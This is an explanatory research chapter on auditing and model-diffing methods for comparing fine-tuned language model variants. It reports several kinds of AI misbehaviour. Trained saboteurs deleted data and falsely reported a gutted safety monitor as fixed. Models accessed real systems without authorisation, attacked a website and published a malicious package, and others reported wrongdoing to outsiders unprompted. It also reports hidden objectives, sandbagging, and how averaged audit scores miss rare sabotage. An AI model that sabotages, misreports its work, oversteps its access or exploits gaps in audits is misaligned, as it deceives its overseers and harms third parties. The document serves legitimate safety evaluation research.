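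A more practical goal may be what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An evaluator could run two variants on the same tasks with a line saying the task is a test, with a line saying it is real, and with neither. If one variant's lead shrinks when the prompt says the task is real, at least part of the lead probably depends on awareness of being tested. A steady lead is weaker evidence that awareness doesn't matter, because the variant may not believe the line.

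## What do open-ended behavioural audits add?

In a behavioural audit, people or AI agents make up situations as they go and follow up anything suspicious, rather than using a fixed set of questions as a benchmark does. This can expose differences between variants that do equally well on ordinary tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four ways, three of which taught it to sabotage the company's work. Capability tests such as GPQA showed no significant differences between the models, but an audit correctly identified the three models trained to sabotage.

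### An audit with Petri, step by step

The audit used an internal version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic released to the public in October 2025. Anthropic has included Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Chen and colleagues used it as the final test of their agents' training methods. Anthropic has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, so that no AI company controls it. Three models take part in an audit: the target, which is the model under test, an auditor and a judge. With the default settings in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, it goes like this:

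1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, or picks one of more than 170 that come with the tool. One of these concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.
2. The auditor plans the conversation, invents the user and writes the target's system prompt. It can also invent tools for the target, such as an email account at a fictional company.
3. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of every tool the target uses, for up to 30 turns. If the target opens the inbox, the auditor writes the emails. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
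4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and justifies each score by citing particular messages.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, to find out what the target really did.

Follow-up experiments can suggest reasons for a behaviour that a simple count would miss. In Anthropic's first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 seeds, several models discovered wrongdoing at a fictional employer and tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then varied one feature of the scenario at a time. The models reported more often when the system prompt gave them freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. But some also tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were partly following a familiar kind of story, not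 only trying to prevent harm.

### Bloom and Petri Dish

Petri is meant for exploring. Once researchers know which behaviour worries them, they can use its companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), to measure how often it occurs. An AI agent reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then writes many scenarios that might provoke the behaviour and plays the user and tools in each. Unlike Petri, it can't go back to an earlier point in a conversation. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

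To check that Bloom measures what it should, the team secretly instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or becoming steadily more enthusiastic. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a high rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, but the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which put other judges at a disadvantage. Bloom is a poor choice when success depends on facts the judge can't check, such as whether a program works.

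Both tools normally invent the target's surroundings. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with that program's own system prompt and tools. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised its "realism win rate", a measure of how hard audits are to distinguish from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of that behaviour.

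### Three saboteurs among five variants

Treutlein and colleagues' experiment is especially useful here because its five models shared a base, a version of Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One was the base itself, one was trained further on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and three were trained further on examples of sabotage, such as deleting test data while claiming to tidy up code. Those three were not trained to hide the sabotage.

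The automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify each of the five models as a saboteur or not, without being told which were. Bowman classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that each of the others was. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32, so Bowman's confidence and the transcripts behind it are better evidence than the perfect score.

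The automated results alone exposed only one saboteur. On average, the other two scored no worse than the harmless models, and the auditor's summary report didn't flag them, although both had stated their intention to sabotage Anthropic in some conversations. The judge had scored most of those conversations correctly. They simply disappeared in the average. Suppose a model commits sabotage in 10 of 2,000 conversations, and each of those scores 10 instead of 3. Its average rises by

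10 × (10 − 3) / 2,000 = 0.035 points,

which is far too little to notice. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the judge had marked as bizarre.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better. But the two harmless variants also scored significantly worse than the released model, so an evaluator who relied on that comparison might have wrongly flagged them as well. Saboteurs that hid their intentions or recognised the audit as a test would have been harder to catch by any of these methods.

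### How often auditors find what someone planted

Bowman's task was an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less successful game at the UK's AI Security Institute. Auditors there looked for models that hid their abilities, and they classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five in a second round.

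People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, and a handful of games is too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including flattery, a secret loyalty to one country, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 variants.

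The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an AI classifier counted the audit as a success if any was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
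| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Answers from the target with its activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A batch of answers that the target had to begin with given words | 51.6% |
| A batch of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| A batch of plain texts continued by the target | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the target's outputs at once. When Haiku had to use the same techniques by itself, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the audits that allowed Haiku to have the target continue plain text, it never tried this. Much of the gain therefore came from trying more approaches.

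Having the target write the user's side of a conversation can reveal behaviour that ordinary chat rarely shows. The model that favoured Anthropic employees behaved normally towards everyone else, so the investigator rarely noticed anything when chatting with it. But when the model wrote the user's messages, its users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

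Petri did poorly partly because its seeds mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved. When the investigator had Petri's results, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had spent its time following Petri's leads and asked the target fewer of its own questions. Human auditors given a list of suspected behaviours could easily make the same mistake.

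Success also varied with the target's training, which the averages don't show. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, but only 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and then through preference optimisation not to confess. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that a variant is safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a variant has a hidden fault, and uses an audit that finds such faults 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

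(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) = 14%.

With a detection rate of 58%, it would be about 9%. Real faults could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But the ten guesses made the game easier than a real audit, where someone has to decide which suspicion to act on.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

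In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company turned off some of the safeguards around its models so that the safeguards wouldn't interfere with the tests.

OpenAI found the Claude models slightly better than o3 at obeying a system prompt when a user tried to talk them out of it, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less but made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's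 tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

The exchange was useful because each company faced tests it hadn't chosen. Anthropic's tests covered some areas that OpenAI hadn't focused on, such as bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. But OpenAI warns against exact comparisons, and its own results support that warning. For the system-prompt test, human testers had searched for conversations that broke OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Claude scored well partly because nobody had searched for its weak points. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

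### Comparing two variants by audit

Two fine-tuned variants of one base model are easier to compare fairly because the same evaluator can run both in the same way. The set-up in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is a good starting point. Every target was tested on the same 181 seeds, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, for a total of 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript separately.

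Anthropic published separate scores for each behaviour instead of a single rank. Readers could therefore see that the GPT models rarely took drastic action nobody had requested, and that Grok 4 more often took such action and then misrepresented it when questioned. An average over all behaviours could have hidden that combination.

With three judges, each target received 1,086 scores, six from each of 181 seeds, so they aren't 1,086 independent observations. It is better to average each variant's scores for a seed and then compare the two variants seed by seed, as in a paired comparison of benchmark questions. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the ten-point scale, the standard error is 1.5/√181, or 0.11 points, and an evaluator could detect an average gap of about 0.22 points.

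Detecting rare behaviour takes many more conversations. The auditor improvises, so the same seed can lead to different conversations. If a variant misbehaves in 5% of conversations from a certain seed, two runs have a 10% chance of catching it, and a 90% chance takes 45 runs. Running every seed 45 times would cost too much, but an evaluator can use a few runs of each to find suspicious seeds and then repeat those seeds for both variants. The comparison should use only the new conversations, because the first ones stood out partly by luck.

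The judges shouldn't know which variant wrote a transcript or which one the developer hopes will win, so it is best to remove names and mix the transcripts together. Using several judges also helps, because they differ in consistency as well as in preferences. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's varied a lot. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so people should check a sample from each variant. Because both variants belong to the same family, a bias towards one company's models matters less here than in a comparison between companies, but a bias towards polite or cautious wording could matter just as much.

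Because Petri can go back in a conversation, a variant that refuses may face several more attempts at persuasion than one that gives in immediately. This is sensible when looking for failures, but it makes the two scores harder to compare. Meridian Labs lets users turn this feature off. Bloom can also send every model the same single message, which makes the comparison stricter but removes the follow-up questions that make an audit worthwhile.

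### How the auditor affects the result

Even with identical rules for both variants, a different auditor might reverse their order. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work when acting as judges. They then changed Bloom's settings and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For m settings, the average rank correlation between two of them is

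(mW − 1) / (m − 1).

Across four conversation lengths, W was 0.63, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.51. Across four levels of reasoning effort for the evaluating model, W was 0.38 and the average correlation only 0.17. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three models was unstable. Four models are too few to show how unstable such rankings generally are, but the result is a good reason to repeat an audit with other settings before announcing that one of two similar variants is better.

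Some auditors are also much better than others at bringing out a behaviour. When Opus 4.1 played the user, the model instructed to grow steadily more enthusiastic scored about 6 points above the ordinary one. When GPT-5 played the user, with the same scenarios and judge, the gap was about 1 point. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models were nearly identical.

Changing the auditor does not help if nobody has thought of the seed that would reveal a problem. Anthropic sensibly advises people writing seeds to brainstorm widely, using real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. But this would be unlikely to produce a seed about fish, which an auditor would have needed to catch the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned recipes.

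Scores from different years are hard to compare because the tools keep changing. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added 70 seeds, rewrote old ones and had a classifier send back unrealistic messages. The rewriting and the classifier together cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took drastic action on their own initiative less often, although their weights hadn't changed. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that some had probably overlooked the temptation, which now came later and among more ordinary material. Anthropic adds that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, since their size depends on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave.

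So a developer who wants to know whether a new variant is better than last year's has to audit both again. A full run of Petri takes a few hours and costs a fair amount in fees for the three models, and people then have to read the results. This is manageable for a company about to release a product, but much harder for a hobbyist with twenty merges of Mistral-7B.

### Real incidents and decisions to release

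Nothing a model does in a simulated audit has real consequences, so real incidents can add evidence that audits don't provide, although they lack a controlled comparison. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes incidents, disclosed in July, in which several Claude models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

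According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Believing they were in a simulation may have made the models more reckless, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognises a test.

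Anthropic tested that explanation in September by editing one of the transcripts to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. The test is more informative than the incident itself because it separates a mistaken belief that the target is simulated from a willingness to attack even if it may be real. But it used only one transcript, and the instructions had told the model to carry out an attack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also says the models never tried to hide what they had done and in some cases tried to stop the task.

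In October 2026, Anthropic published another report, on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. Disclosures like these are valuable, but they can't be used to rank models or companies. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and a widely used variant has more opportunities to cause them than a rarely used one. Evaluators comparing variants can probably best use these incidents as seeds, by rebuilding the situation in a properly isolated environment and running both variants through it many times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further precaution, a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

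Alignment tests can also lead a developer to withhold a model, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That decision needs a minimum standard, because the better of two variants may still be too dangerous to release. Petri's average scores can't provide one because they depend so much on the choice of seeds. A developer can instead require that a new variant do no worse than the current product on the same seeds, and name particular acts that would block a release. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed. A single confirmed transcript like that is a good reason to hold a model back, whatever its average score.

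## Can comparing the models' internals reveal what fine-tuning changed?

Researchers who have the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model can run both on the same text and compare their activations, a method called model diffing. This lets them look for changes without first guessing, as an auditor does, which situation would reveal them.

### Subtracting one model from the other

The internals of two models are simple to compare when the models share a base. Both networks have the same layers and the same number of activations in each layer, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that each activation keeps roughly the same role. An evaluator can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's. Activations in unrelated models don't correspond in this way, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) had to train another network on 100 million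 pairs of activations before comparing Llama with Qwen.

The basic quantity is the average difference at token position j over N texts:

δⱼ = (1/N) · Σ [h_variant,ⱼ(x) − h_base,ⱼ(x)],

where h(x) is a model's list of activations for text x. Differences peculiar to one text mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning changed everywhere.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) calculated this for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad medical advice or hide a secret word. The starting model was usually a chat model rather than a base model. The team used only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

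To interpret the resulting numbers, the team inserted δ into the network while it processed a simple prompt to see which words became likely, and also steered the variant along δ while it wrote. The team calls this combination the Activation Difference Lens. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks" and "investments". When the team steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

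An AI investigator, GPT-5, used these results to try to work out what each variant had learned, and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the variants, compared with 39% without the lens, even with 50 prompts. A correct answer at this level could be fairly vague, such as recognising that a model gave bad advice. The investigator got most of the details right for 30% of variants with the lens and 1% without it.

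### Why narrow training is easy to detect

These variants are probably much easier to interpret than most models on a leaderboard. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking-related text, even where the topic is irrelevant. To test this explanation, the team replaced the part of the variant's activations along δ with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved them on ordinary web text in two, as expected if δ reflected overfitting.

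Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces a lot, even when there was only one unrelated document for every ten about the topic. When the two were mixed equally, the investigator no longer reliably found the objective. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with diluted training data by comparing logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. For each token v in the vocabulary, they calculate

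Δ(v) = logit_variant(v) − logit_base(v).

They suggest doing this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, noting the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and finding which tokens appear most often across them. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models like chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs. In all, tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs appeared, which is impressive for one pass over ordinary text. But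 the researchers already had the list of beliefs to match tokens against, and an auditor couldn't tell from "chocolate" alone what the model does with chocolate.

### Crosscoders

An average difference lumps every change together. To separate the changes, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the activations, and many features match a recognisable concept such as sarcasm. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models:

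1. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder receives both sets of activations.
2. An encoder converts them into one short list of active features, with a strength fⱼ for each feature j.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations, one for each model. Each feature has its own direction in each decoder, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat), and each decoder adds up its directions in proportion to the strengths.
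4. Training makes the rebuilt activations more accurate while keeping the number of active features small.

If only the chat model uses a feature, the feature's vector in the base decoder should shrink to zero. The models share a feature when its vector has substantial length in both decoders.

The first crosscoders found many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed with Gemma 2 2B that most of these were also present in the base model. The fault lay in the training penalty, which for each feature was

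fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If a feature matters only slightly in the base model, setting its base direction to zero can save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The penalty also doesn't favour one shared feature over two separate copies. With directions of length 1, a shared feature costs f(1 + 1) = 2f, and a chat-only feature with a base-only twin costs f + f, which is the same.

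The fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on length with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of texts, so a pair of twin features takes up two places instead of the one a shared feature would need. The team checked the results by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most features from the old method failed this check, and most from the new one passed.

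The surviving features include ones that respond to false statements by the user and to harmful requests, both of which are relevant to alignment. The features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

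Even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, so it misses much of what chat training changed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small, by reserving part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share.

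### Features behind emergent misalignment

Researchers have learned most about harmful changes by studying emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that training on narrow bad data can cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, is active mainly on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned variants made them behave better. The amount its activity rose also distinguished all the misaligned variants in the study from the aligned ones.

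The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. It was clearly more active in variants trained on only 5% bad data, which scored 0% for misalignment. The test detected misalignment only in variants trained on at least 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The increase in the 5% variants could be a false alarm, or it could reflect a real tendency that the 44 test questions missed, like the cue-dependent misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. The team's reward-hacking variant provides better evidence that the feature can reveal a change the main test misses. The feature was also more active in that variant, which scored 0% on the main test but had become more deceptive.

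Finding such features is harder when evaluators don't know what to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned variants of four open models with variants trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases, and of the 200 with the largest decreases, had no apparent connection to alignment. The researchers used the features' descriptions to pick about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. But the size of a feature's change didn't predict its effect, so an evaluator can't identify the harmful features just by ranking them by how much they changed.

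*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for the relevant directions in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. It compared the model's activations on identical answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Removing the resulting persona directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method isn't yet a practical safeguard.

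### Trait directions as an early warning

The same kind of contrast can produce a direction for a named trait, such as honesty. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits. For each, they gave the original model five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, each with 30 questions. The trait direction d is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and calculated

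drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d,

where h̄₀ is the average activation before training and h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k. Each checkpoint thus has seven drift values. A statistical model, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, used them to predict the rate of misaligned answers.

On three datasets not used to fit it, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (about four of 217) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones (about five of 251). These rates are less certain than the number of checkpoints suggests, because there were only 36 runs and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor gave its first warning no later than the behavioural test did. A warning at the same checkpoint takes less compute than a behavioural test but doesn't predict the danger in advance.

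Harmless training on GSM8K mathematics problems also caused Llama and Gemma to drift in the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, but less. The monitor may also need refitting when the training method changes. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, the main drift levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

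A trait direction is useful for comparing variants only if it means the same thing in each, and there is some encouraging evidence that it does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models of 27 to 70 billion weights play up to 275 roles, and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical in the base and chat versions. Within a conversation, movement away from the assistant end of this range also predicted bad behaviour. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

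*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found four such directions informative at different stages of training, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a full map of a model's traits survives fine-tuning. The directions' labels may also be imprecise. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that trait directions are partly entangled with refusal, so a variant whose internals look less sycophantic may just refuse more.

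### Larger changes and realistic training

Most of this evidence comes from variants that researchers made misaligned on purpose. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead studied real reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and the model DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It trained small networks to imitate how reasoning training had changed the models. In the smaller model, many of the features in these networks had no visible link to reasoning. About 2.5% of the features accounted for the model's tendency to write words like "wait". Apart from those features, this tendency depended largely on computation already present in the base model.

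Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of the activations, and a second network tries to rebuild them from it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared both tools with the Activation Difference Lens on three misaligned variants of Qwen2.5-7B. An AI investigator used each tool's output to describe the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5.

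| Variant trained on | Difference lens | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | Five prompts, no internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three tools beat prompting alone, but three variants are too few to say which tool is best. The autoencoder failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, so a shared base helps only while the variants remain fairly close to it.

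### From a difference to a verdict

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on closed commercial models, because they don't have the weights. Diff Mining needs only logits, but for the whole vocabulary and from both models. Without that access, evaluators have to compare the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. This worked about as well as running the answers through a sparse autoencoder. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used far more tables. Both failed on a Gemma variant trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers. Access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

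A detected change also isn't necessarily bad. A more active feature for harmful requests could mean that a variant has become more willing to help with them or better at refusing them, and only testing its behaviour can show which. Not every difference is due to fine-tuning, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself is still a challenge.

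Ranking variants by their internals is even harder because there is no agreed scale. Two of the Llama variants that Nghiem and colleagues trained had drifted almost equally far along the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. All seven drift values together did distinguish the two variants, but only after the researchers had fitted those values to results from a behavioural test. The monitor's scale therefore comes from a short list of questions, and it can miss the same things that Domingues and colleagues found such lists miss.

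Internal comparisons are more useful for deciding what to test. If "fish" had appeared near the top of a list of boosted tokens for the model trained on poisoned recipes, an auditor could have written a seed about fishing in a minute and run it on both variants.
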